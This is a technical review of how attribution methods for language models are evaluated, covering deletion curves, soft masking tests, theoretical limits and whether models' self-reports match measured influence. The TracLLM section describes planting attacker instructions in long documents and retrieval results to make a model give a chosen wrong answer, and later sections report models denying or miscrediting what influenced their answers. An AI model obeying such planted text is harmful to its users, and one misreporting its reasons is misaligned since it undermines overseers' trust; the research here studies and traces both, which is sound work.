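| P1 (boxes), P2 (apples), P3 (gives away 2) | 0.60 |
| P1, P2 | 0.66 |
| P2, P3 | 0.134 |
| P2 | 0.15 |
| P3 | 0.03 |
| None | 0.02 |

A method that picks P1 and P2 gets a comprehensiveness of 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57 and a sufficiency of 0.60 − 0.66 = −0.06. A method that picks P3 gets the same two scores, swapped. Keeping only the chosen words is the same as removing all the others, so the sufficiency of a selection always equals the comprehensiveness of the words it leaves out.

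That may explain a result from Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They measured the sufficiency of words that people had marked as the reasons for a label, using six datasets and four small models. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone made a positive verdict more likely than the whole sentence did. They had expected that when sufficiency was good, a model could easily learn to spot the marked words or would classify better after training on them, but they found neither. They conclude that the measure captures the effect of the surrounding words, and prefer to call it contextual impact. Averaged overall, it was positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT on the same marked words. A sufficiency of −0.06 therefore means little by itself, and is mainly useful for comparing selections of the same size on the same model and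 text.

A deletion curve avoids choosing the size of the selection. The researcher removes the words in order of their scores and records $q_k$, the output's probability after $k$ removals as a share of its starting value. The test called RISE, after a method for explaining image classifiers, takes the area under this curve:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{q_{k-1} + q_k}{2}$$

where $K$ is the total number of removals. If a method ranks P1 first, then P2, then P3, the probability of G1 goes from 0.60 to 0.134, 0.03 and 0.02, and the area is 0.26. If it ranks P3 first, then P1, then P2, the probability rises to 0.66 before falling to 0.15 and 0.02, and the area is 0.62. The smaller area belongs to the better order.

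RISE uses only the order of the scores. Walker and Ewetz also use MAS, which they and two colleagues introduced in 2024 to check the sizes of the scores as well. In outline, MAS compares $q_k$ with $d_k$, the share of the total score held by the words still in the prompt, and takes the area under $q_k + |q_k - d_k|$. If P1 and P2 each have half the score, removing P1 leaves $d_1$ = 0.5 but cuts the probability to 22% of its starting value, and this gap counts against the method.

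This can penalise a reasonable explanation. G1 depends on both the boxes and the apples, so equal credit seems right, and it gives a MAS area of 0.38. Giving P1 90% of the credit and P2 10% improves the area to 0.33, because removing P1 alone eliminates most of the probability. When an output depends on several words together, MAS therefore favours explanations that concentrate credit on the word removed first.

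### Prompts unlike anything in training

The most common objection to all these tests is that they give the model text unlike any it saw in training. A prompt with every fifth word missing, or with a row of end-of-text tokens in the middle of a paragraph, may lower the output's probability because it is gibberish rather than because it lost information. If so, a method might score well by finding the words whose removal most garbles the prompt, such as a sentence's main verb.

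The objection is weaker for large spans. If a search system has supplied 50 documents, deleting one leaves a prompt as ordinary as before, but deleting "has" from "Tom has 3 boxes" leaves a much stranger one. Most influence graphs of long texts use sentences or whole messages as nodes, so this problem affects them less than it affects heat maps of single tokens, as long as the test deletes a sentence rather than replacing it with odd tokens.

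Kamp and colleagues computed sufficiency twice, once with the surrounding words deleted and once with them masked. The results were similar, both for models trained to fill in masks and for models that weren't. The choice between deleting and masking therefore seems to matter little, but both may distort the output in the same way.

Another reply is to replace the removed words with plausible ones. *Counterfactuals as a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) proposes testing methods with counterfactuals, fluent rewritten versions of the text, so that the altered prompt still resembles ordinary writing. But the result then depends on the rewriting as well as on the scores, just as an edge weight depends on what replaces "3 boxes". This kind of test measures whether the chosen words can change the output, which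 is slightly different from whether the original words produced it.

Shilpika and colleagues average over every possible replacement for a token, which avoids relying on any one rewriting. But their score covers one token at a time, while a deletion curve removes many together. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the exact average over two positions has 2.5 billion terms.

Another approach is to change the model rather than the test, by training it on text with missing tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because training does nothing to make them a valid way to intervene on the model. Their diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore tokens that have been replaced with a marker meaning "no information at this position". The share of hidden tokens varies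 from none to all during training, so masked prompts are like the model's training inputs at every stage of a deletion curve.

This answers the objection for Steerling-8B, but with some loss of performance. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, though those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. A deletion test on Steerling-8B also doesn't show whether an attribution method would be faithful on Llama. And a familiar mask doesn't solve the problem of repeated information. In the prompt about the doctor and his patient, a model that is good at restoring hidden words will more easily infer one from the other.

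### Masking at random

Soft tests deal with the problem differently, by turning each token's score into a probability of keeping it. A token with a score of 0.9 is kept in nine out of ten random masks, and one with a score of 0.2 in two out of ten. Zhao and Shan used two soft tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, to evaluate ReAGent. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) explains how these tests work and where they fail.

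Both tests compare the model's next-token predictions before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \Bigl[ \sum_w \bigl( \sqrt{P(w)} - \sqrt{P'(w)} \bigr)^2 \Bigr]^{1/2}$$

where $P(w)$ and $P'(w)$ are the two probabilities of token $w$. The distance is 0 when the predictions agree and 1 when they have no token in common. Let $H_0$ be the distance after blanking out the whole prompt, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to survive, and $H_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when the probabilities are reversed and high-scoring tokens tend to disappear. Then

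$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{drop}}}{H_0}$$

These are soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. If $H_0$ is 0.8, $H_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.2 and $H_{\text{drop}}$ is 0.6, both scores are 0.75.

The name "soft" is a little misleading, because in any one trial a token's embedding either stays intact or becomes a row of zeros. Zeroed embeddings also never occurred in training, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may still differ from natural text.

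More seriously, they found that the average of a method's scores determines how many tokens are kept. A method whose scores average 0.5 keeps about half the prompt, and one whose scores average 0.1 keeps about a tenth. The first method will usually preserve more of the prediction and get a higher Soft-NS, even if both rank the tokens in the same order.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average hits the same target $\pi$:

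$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the scores of the prompt's $m$ tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.64, 0.04 and 0.01. The averages are 0.37 and 0.23. With $\alpha$ = ½, the second method's scores become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which also average 0.37, and their order stays the same. The corrected tests, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, repeat this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random masks for each, and take the area under the resulting curve.

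The correction changed the rankings greatly. The change is clearest on IMDb, a set of film reviews, for which Huang and Chan reported the original Soft-NS scores for Llama 3.1 8B. They included their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, and random scores as a control. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's representation to zero.

| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS |
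|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention (last layer) | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method because they kept more words. After the correction, random scores came last on this dataset, and attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two. This makes any ranking based on uncorrected soft tests doubtful, including Zhao and Shan's comparisons between ReAGent and methods with much sparser scores.

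It is less clear whether the corrected tests can be used to distinguish between good methods. Random scores had the lowest π-Soft-NS average over five datasets on both main models, as they should if the test works. But ReAGent did worse than the other methods, whose averages ranged only from 0.487 to 0.505 on one model and from 0.454 to 0.467 on the other. Huang and Chan also note that the methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the prompt is kept. They can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

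On π-Soft-NC, random scores beat three of the eight methods on one main model, two on the other, and three of seven on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Grad-ELLM had the best average on all three models, but there are two reasons to doubt its lead:

- On one of the main models, the scores for a single dataset, BoolQ, ran from 1.56 to 2.40, so partly masking the prompt moved the prediction much further than blanking it out. Either the blank prompt happened to produce a prediction close to the original, or the half-masked text confused the model. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls from first to fourth on that model, and random scores fall behind every method except ReAGent.
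- Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM should use separately for each dataset and model, by trying up to five settings and keeping the one that did best on these same tests. On the other main model it leads by only 0.520 to 0.517, a margin that this choice could easily produce.

ReAGent's poor results also warrant caution, because Huang and Chan stopped it after 32 steps to save time, while Zhao and Shan reported that it needs more than 100 on average.

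Huang and Chan also ran the tests with the model's attention fixed to what it was for the intact prompt. This prevents the model from shifting its attention to make up for the missing information, so the tests measure only what the tokens' content contributed along the original routes. Several methods consistently beat raw attention weights under this condition. Huang and Chan take this as a sign that some of the words a model attends to have little effect on its output.

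The correction cannot cover the whole range when a method gives many words a score of exactly zero, as some methods used for influence graphs do. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so if 70% of the words score zero, no power can bring the average above 0.30. ContextCite's regression sets many coefficients to zero, and CAGE clips negative scores to zero. Testing such methods across the whole range would require first giving those words small positive scores, and the choice of scores would affect the result.

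### Grading removal by removal

The first step of a deletion test makes the same measurement as leave-one-out, so leave-one-out has an advantage unrelated to how the model works. AttriCoT and DeltaTrace have similar advantages in their own tests. Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper limit for deletion tests that track probability. Their own deletion test counts how often removing words changes the predicted label, which may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage. Value Zeroing still had the best average on Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.286 (higher is better), but on Mistral 7B it scored 0.283, below attention's 0.302.

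In CAGE's results, using the same replacement as the test gave leave-one-out little advantage over ReAGent. Leave-one-out and the deletion test both replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens, while ReAGent used words predicted by another model. Without the graph, leave-one-out had the smaller RISE area in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and neither method ever led by more than 0.02. Both methods alter text, so these comparisons can't show whether such methods have an advantage over those that use gradients.

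What the curve tracks matters more. Walker and Ewetz say they measure the "output probability" at each step. They use "output" for the part of the reply that the graph explains, but their description would also fit the whole reply. Different explanations score well under the two readings. Tom's problem shows this if we add a fourth phrase that influences nothing, "He also has a dog".

Suppose first that the curve tracks only the explained line, G3, "The answer is 10". The lines before it stay in the context, so removing the boxes, the apples or the dog hardly matters. Once P3 is removed, the order of the other phrases makes no difference. The curve therefore doesn't measure CAGE's main achievement, which is ranking the boxes and apples above irrelevant text.

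Now suppose the curve tracks the whole reply. Removing the boxes makes G1 much less likely, so a method that removes them before the dog gets a smaller area. CAGE does this. Row attribution looks only at direct influence on G3, so it gives the boxes, the apples and the dog zero each and orders them arbitrarily. CAGE should do better than row attribution here, but adding up the leave-one-out scores for all three lines should do better still, because it ranks the boxes and apples, at 1.5 nats each, above P3, at 0.5. CAGE ranks P3 first because it measures what the answer depended on. A curve for the whole reply therefore rewards a method for explaining the whole reply, which CAGE isn't meant to do.

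Walker and Ewetz's figures suggest that the curves track more than the probability of the explained sentences. Without the graph, leave-one-out lost to the version that measures Kullback–Leibler divergence in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, for example by 0.305 to 0.249 for Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA. Both versions make the same replacements, but leave-one-out measures how far each one lowers the probability of the explained sentences, so it should be hard to beat on a curve of that same probability. The result isn't proof, because effects that appear only when several sentences are missing could also explain it.

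CAGE wins all 120 comparisons, but they don't directly test its main claim, that credit should pass from the answer back through the reasoning. Every test that keeps the stored reply fixed measures direct influence, whether on one line or several. A suitable test would delete the phrases that CAGE ranks highest, let the model write new replies, and count how often it still answers 10.

### Planting the evidence

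Researchers can also put the cause into the prompt themselves and check whether a method finds it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) did this in *TracLLM* with attacks on language models. They planted the same instruction, to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question, in five random places in documents of about 10,000 to 18,000 words on average. They then cut each document into 100-word passages. When Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong answer, each method had to pick out the five passages most responsible. In a second set of tests, they planted five false passages per question in a database, from which a search system retrieved 50 passages for the model to read.

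TracLLM narrows its search from groups of passages to single passages. With 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25, scores each group and keeps the best five. It then splits those in half, scores the ten new groups, and continues until five single passages remain. It scores the groups in three ways: by leave-one-out, by the probability of the output with only that group in the prompt, and by a variant of the Shapley value. The variant averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning adds nothing when the rest of the chain is missing. A passage's final score is the highest of the three.

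The table shows the share of the five named passages that contained planted text, for one dataset from each set of tests.

| Method | Instructions in long documents (MuSiQue) | False passages among search results (NQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Each passage by itself | 0.94 | 0.87 |
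| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 |

On MuSiQue, TracLLM found 77% of the passages that contained planted text. It couldn't have found them all, because it listed only five passages and there were about six to find. Some planted instructions ran across two passages. With more samples, Shapley values did as well as TracLLM, but took 31 minutes per output instead of 7.

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one of the five copies of the instruction leaves four. It correctly measures the effect of removing one copy, but the test checks how much of the planted text a method finds. Scoring each passage by itself suits repeated instructions, since one copy is enough for the attack to work, but it fails when the attack needs two passages together. In one version, the first passage said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea." and the second told the model to reply with Bob's favourite phrase. Scoring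 each passage by itself found 14% of the planted text, while TracLLM found 95%.

A method can pass this test without measuring influence. Wang and colleagues also ranked the MuSiQue passages by how similar in meaning they were to the model's answer, without using the model that generated it. This gave a precision of 0.72, the same as ContextCite's. The planted instruction contains the wrong answer, so comparing passages with the answer is often enough to find it. Tokengeist's benchmark had the same weakness, because its reference graphs show only where information could have come from.

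A major advantage of planted text, though, is that researchers can check whether the model used it by removing it and letting the model answer again. Wang and colleagues did this with three planted passages per question. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong answer that the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Nothing planted | With planted text | After removing the five passages TracLLM named |
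|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0% | 77% | 3% |
| NarrativeQA | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| NQ | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS-MARCO | 9% | 39% | 16% |

This is much better evidence than a deletion curve for a stored reply, because it measures the total effect. In the first three datasets, the model never gave the wrong answer without the planted text, so the planted text caused those answers, and removing the text TracLLM identified almost eliminated them. In HotpotQA, the model gave the attacker's answer 17% of the time even without the planted text, so some of the answers counted as successful attacks would probably have been the same without it. A method that gave the planted passages low scores in those cases would be right. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by measuring the output's probability with no context. If it is high, the model's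 own knowledge is part of the cause.

Even a clean result can show only that a method finds the right set of planted passages, not that it divides the credit among them correctly. When three copies of an instruction produce a wrong answer, the model may have relied mostly on the last one, but the scoring treats all three as equally correct.

Walker and Ewetz test the opposite ability, ignoring what doesn't matter, by inserting filler sentences into maths problems. They count every original sentence as needed and every filler as irrelevant. But some problems in SVAMP, one of the two collections they used, deliberately include irrelevant details, so some of the sentences counted as needed aren't. The model might also know a published problem from training and hardly use the sentences that a person would need. The fillers may also affect the output, since "Unrelated sentence." appears several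 times in each prompt and the model may respond by remarking on it or numbering its steps. A faithful method should then give the fillers some credit for those lines, but this scoring would count that as a mistake.

Planted instructions are a better test than filler because they produce an answer that the model would almost never give otherwise. But they are also unusually easy to trace, because an instruction to output a certain phrase contains that phrase, has a large effect and requires no intermediate reasoning. So a method that finds planted instructions may still fail to trace the airline agent's refund promise, which depended on a field in a record, a decision about eligibility and a customer's remark about health.

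### What theory rules out

Two theoretical results appear to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with plain Shapley values is guaranteed to find all the passages responsible for an output if two conditions hold. The list it returns must be long enough to include them all, and the output must appear either exactly when all of those passages are present or exactly when at least one of them is.

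These are the first two cases in the earlier table of interactions, "the output needs both words" and "either word suffices". The guarantee doesn't cover every other case, such as the simplified film review in which "never" and "fails" both had Shapley values of zero. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to plant text that works and also escapes TracLLM. That follows for simple attacks, but the theorem doesn't cover attacks that make passages interact in more complicated ways.

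Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, if the possible models are varied enough, scores from complete and linear attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model behaves when an input changes. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

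A model with one input shows the basic problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input be 2, and compare

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad g(x) = 2x - \frac{3}{4}x^2$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Since there is only one input, a complete method must give it a score of 1 in both cases. But if the input rises from 2 to 2.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.05 and the output of $g$ falls to 0.89. The score depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints, so we can't use it to tell which model we have or how the output changes near the real input.

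The two results don't conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about the model. Wang and colleagues assume that the output depends on the passages in one of two simple ways, which makes the scores enough to identify the passages. Bilodeau and colleagues allow almost any dependence, so identical scores can go with opposite behaviour. Their theorems are about the worst case, so they show that completeness and linearity can't guarantee useful scores, but not that the scores for an ordinary prompt to Llama are useless.

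The theorems also don't cover most of the methods used to build influence graphs. Leave-one-out isn't complete, because it gives neither of two facts credit when either one is enough. CAGE's shares always add up to 1, but clipping and division make them non-linear. Falling outside the theorems doesn't make either method more informative about other prompts. Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing "Tom has 3 boxes", but the model could respond in almost any way to "Tom has 5 boxes" and that measurement would be the same. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it directly. For Tom's problem, that means changing the 3 to a 5 and letting the model write several new replies.

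## Do the words found match the reasons that models and people give?

Jiang and colleagues found that models often deny the influence of words that changed their output. They tested two Qwen 3.5 models and two Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on maths problems (GSM8K), questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and exam questions (MMLU).

### Asking a model about a single word

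The word-level test checks whether words in the model's reasoning influence later ones. For each word the model wrote, the researchers delete the earlier words of the reasoning one at a time and check whether the most likely next token changes. They call a deleted word a pivot word if that token changes and the word the model actually wrote starts with either the old token or the new one. They then show the model the problem and its reasoning so far, with the pivot word marked, and tell it which word came next. They ask whether that next word would change without the pivot word, and the model must answer yes or no.

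The response-level test applies leave-one-out to each prompt word and keeps those that change the stored reply's average log-probability by at least 0.1 nats per token, in either direction. This is a large effect, since it totals 20 nats over a 200-token reply. The model is then asked whether the reply depends on each word.

The table shows how often the models answered no, across the three datasets:

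| Test | Qwen models | Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| Word level | 31.3–79.7% | 10.7–46.4% |
| Response level | 18.0–68.0% | 9.1–41.2% |

Jiang and colleagues report that the Qwen models deny more than the Gemma models in both tests. The response-level results don't consistently show this pattern. On TruthfulQA, the larger Qwen model denied 18.0% of the influential words and the smaller Gemma model denied 26.5%. On MMLU, the figures were 25.0% and 41.2%, though the Qwen figure is based on only eight words.

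The response-level question is also leading. It asks whether the reply uses the word's value, quantity or specific meaning, and tells the model that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. A model that follows these instructions will answer no for "and" however much the word changed the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't try a neutral version. The word-level question is fairer because it gives no such hints and asks about the same deletion that the researchers measured.

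Neither test includes the control needed to tell whether the models can identify what influenced their output. The researchers report how often the models deny the influence of words that did matter, but not how often they deny the influence of words whose removal changes nothing. Without that comparison, a denial rate could reflect only a general tendency to answer yes or no. A model that always answered no, for example, would deny every pivot word. The Gemma models' lower denial rates at the word level may mean only that they are more inclined to answer yes, whatever the word.

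### What a changed word shows

In the paper's main example, the smaller Qwen model has written "completely safe and harmless. While they are not a", and its most likely next word is "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowers the probability of "complete" to 8.5% and makes "significant" the most likely next word, at 12.1%. When asked, the model answers that the "and" is irrelevant.

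The word "and" does influence "complete", and the edge from one to the other in an influence graph would weigh ln(14.4/8.5), or about 0.53 nats. But "and" became a pivot word only because "complete" and "significant" were nearly tied, so a drop of 0.18 nats would have been enough to change the choice. If "complete" had started at 90%, the same 0.53 nats would have lowered it to 53%, and no other word could have overtaken it. The test therefore finds small influences when the model is uncertain and misses influences of the same size when it is confident. To answer the question correctly, the model would have to know that "significant" was a close second as well as that "and" had some effect.

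Part of the drop may also come from broken grammar, as it could for "Tom has 3 boxes", or from every later word moving one position forward. Jiang and colleagues checked the effect of position for prompt words by blanking a word's stored vectors instead of deleting the word. On GSM8K, the two versions of their method picked the same word for more than 90% of questions. They report no such check for pivot words.

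They also collected 150 pivot words that the smaller Qwen model had called irrelevant. Three of the paper's authors each rated a different 50 of these words, and overall they judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning. Because they rated different words, their agreement can't be measured. The judges and the model also answered different questions. A word can be superfluous to an argument and still affect the wording of the next sentence.

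People, GPT-5.6 and a Gemini model answered the same question as Qwen, the model under test, in a separate comparison on GSM8K. Their answers agreed with Qwen's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 to 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 and Gemini, which have no access to Qwen's internals, agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.68 to 0.72. This suggests that a model asked about its own influences mostly reads the text and judges which words look important, as an outsider would.

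A faithful graph of single words has to include the "and", even though a plausible explanation of "complete" would leave it out. A reader who sees that edge may reasonably suspect a software bug. Some researchers remove such tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), for example, excludes punctuation and formatting marks from its attribution scores to reduce noise. This makes the scores easier to read but would also hide a formatting mark that affected the answer. It seems safer to measure every token and let the reader hide the small ones.

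### Suppressing the words that models deny

Jiang and colleagues then used the denials to improve accuracy. Their method, Online KV Suppression, has the model write a reply and ranks the prompt's words by influence. Starting with the most influential word, it asks the model whether each one is relevant and stops at the first that the model calls irrelevant. It then zeroes that word's key and value vectors, which later tokens read through attention, and has the model write a new reply.

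The largest gain was for the smaller Qwen model on GSM8K, where accuracy rose by 8.9 points. Averaged over five datasets, the four models gained between 1.1 and 3.9 points. The table compares different choices of word on GSM8K:

| What the researchers suppressed | Qwen 4B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| The most influential word | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| The most influential denied word | 81.2% | 87.8% |
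| Another denied word, chosen at random | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| The least influential denied word | 74.5% | 86.1% |
| A fixed list of function words | 75.8% | 86.6% |

For Qwen, a random denied word gave more than a third of the gain, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right word. The rest of the gain suggests that the influence scores are useful. The gap was also smaller when the researchers sampled five replies to each of 300 questions. Accuracy was 74.1% with no suppression, 77.5% with the fixed list and 79.6% with the full method, with standard deviations of up to 2.3 points.

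Unlike the pivot words, these results can show an effect on the final answer, because the model writes a new reply. Qwen's final answer changed on 23.0% of the GSM8K questions where a word was suppressed. It went from wrong to right on 13.5% and from right to wrong on 4.6%.

But better accuracy doesn't prove that the suppressed words were irrelevant. Many came from the instructions, including "concise" for the larger Qwen model and "short" for the larger Gemma model. An instruction to be concise could well hurt a model's arithmetic, so ignoring it could improve accuracy even though the word was relevant. In a timing test, the second replies took about as long to write as the first, which counts against this explanation, but the test had only five questions per model.

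The method also does not depend on a model's self-knowledge. When GPT-5.6 or Gemini judged which words were irrelevant, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose by a further 1.5 to 1.8 points. The judge mainly protects necessary words, such as the numbers in a problem, and a different model can do that at least as well.

### Counting false credit as well as denials

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) has the control that the pivot-word test lacks. The researchers asked models factual questions and added a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information that the answer relied on, or "none".

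To test whether the suggestion mattered, they removed it and had the model answer four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model had originally given some other answer, or still gave the suggested one in at least three reruns. This measures the total effect on a new answer, so near-ties between words matter much less than in the pivot-word test.

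Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the influential suggestions that a model credited and the others that it correctly left out. A model that always says "none" scores 0.50, and so does one that always credits the user. The eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited other suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
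|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

GPT-5 mini left out only 29% of the influential suggestions, the lowest rate of the eleven models, but it credited the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. Its low rate of denial therefore doesn't show that it identifies what influenced its answers better than the other models do. The rates of denial for Qwen and Gemma could be misleading in the same way.

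Training can make a model's stated reasons more accurate. Zhou and colleagues took answers from open models and rewrote only the last line to match what the reruns had shown. After training on these examples, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When the same lines were shuffled among the examples, it stayed at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. Another version learned to mention the suggestion in its reasoning instead. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final line, the part a user sees, stayed at 0.50.

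The 0.86 overstates what the model learned, because a simple rule does nearly as well. Crediting the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scored 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The harder cases are those where the answer matches, because the model might have given it anyway and the rule credits the user either way. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on these cases from 0.49 to 0.77. For notes in the system prompt, which the training examples didn't include, the score only rose from 0.62 to 0.63. The researchers don't claim that the model is introspecting.

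Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) investigate that possibility more directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to predict whether a target model's answer would change if certain words, such as a hint, were removed from the prompt. A trained copy of the target model predicted this better than other models did. They report the same advantage, even over more capable models, in two tasks about the target's internal activity. They take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, which training can bring out.

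The training labels limit what such a model can learn. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to explain a decision with one word, and takes that word from an attribution method. If the method picks "and" because deleting it broke the grammar, the model will learn to give "and" as its reason. A self-report trained this way is therefore a quick guess at the attribution method's result, including any errors in it.

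### The words that people would choose

For simple tasks, the words that people consider important are often the ones that affect the model's decision. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open models to classify texts and then list the words behind each correct decision. On English film reviews, agreement between the models' lists and those of human annotators was mostly moderate, with a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. Tests that altered the input also showed that the listed words affected the decision. This is expected, since deleting "brilliant" from a short review is likely to change the verdict.

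Gradient-based methods, by contrast, tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens. This may be an error, but a model could also depend on such tokens to identify where the review ends and what kind of answer to give. Human lists can't show which is true. On claims about climate change, the three annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of only 0.36, so even a perfectly plausible explanation would disagree with some of them.

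Another way to compare explanations is to test whether they help someone predict how the model will answer a different question. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. They gave GPT-5-mini the passage and a model's answer to one question, then had it predict the same model's answer to the other. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation of the first answer added to the share of exactly correct predictions. The single words and sentences are those that MExGen ranked highest.

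| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's explanation, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Sentences found by measuring influence were far more useful than the explanation a model gave afterwards, but single words found this way were useless. This is a good reason to use sentences as the nodes of a graph that people will read. Sentence nodes would also avoid showing an isolated "and", although the reader would not know which part of the sentence had the effect.

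The chain of thought helped most, but it isn't necessarily a faithful account of the model's reasons. Llama's chains of thought also improved predictions of the other models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of their benefit came from information about the passage and the questions. The benefit of the sentences is also uncertain, because when Hong and Roth trained a small model on the explanations instead of showing them to GPT-5-mini, only the chains of thought consistently helped. And because the predictions in the table came from GPT-5-mini, they don't show what a human reader would learn.

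### Do attribution displays help readers?

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested the displays of their web application, ELIA, on people. One page shows a heat map of each input token's influence on each output token, and a second AI model describes the heat map in words. Two other pages analyse the model's internal activity.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried all three pages in sessions of about an hour. They rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. The heat map was rated lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5, and participants found it confusing. They preferred displays they could explore, such as a three-dimensional plot that places the prompt among different kinds of task.

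Novices scored 95% on the quiz, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and score, and conclude that ELIA made the analyses easier for beginners to understand. The quiz can't support this conclusion, because the questions may have been easy and no group answered them without the written explanations. With 18 people and scores this close to the maximum, a real difference between the groups would also have been hard to detect.

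Participants also never had to look for a mistake by the model. The study therefore shows which pages they liked and whether they could answer questions about them, but not whether the heat map would help anyone find the cause of a bad answer.

One of ELIA's examples shows how a written explanation can make odd scores seem reasonable. In a text about the capital of France, the input token with the highest average score was a full stop, followed by "The" and "of". The generated description gave each token a role. For example, "of" supposedly linked "capital" to "France", ensuring that the model understood the context and answered "Paris". ELIA's automatic checker marked this as verified because the score for "of", 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08, but it did not test whether the word played that role. In total, ELIA verified 181 of 204 statements about attribution scores, or 89%.

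Zhou and colleagues ran no user study, but they warn of a similar danger in their own method. A reader may take "none" as proof that a model answered from its own knowledge, although even the trained models make mistakes in both directions.

A study of influence graphs would need to measure what readers find separately from how confident they feel. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) has a suitable design. The researchers plant errors in a model's reasoning and display it in six formats. Participants try to identify the faulty step, then rate how far they would rely on the reasoning and whether they would check it first. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigns each participant to one of five conditions, including a useful comparison condition that shows only the question and the AI's answer.

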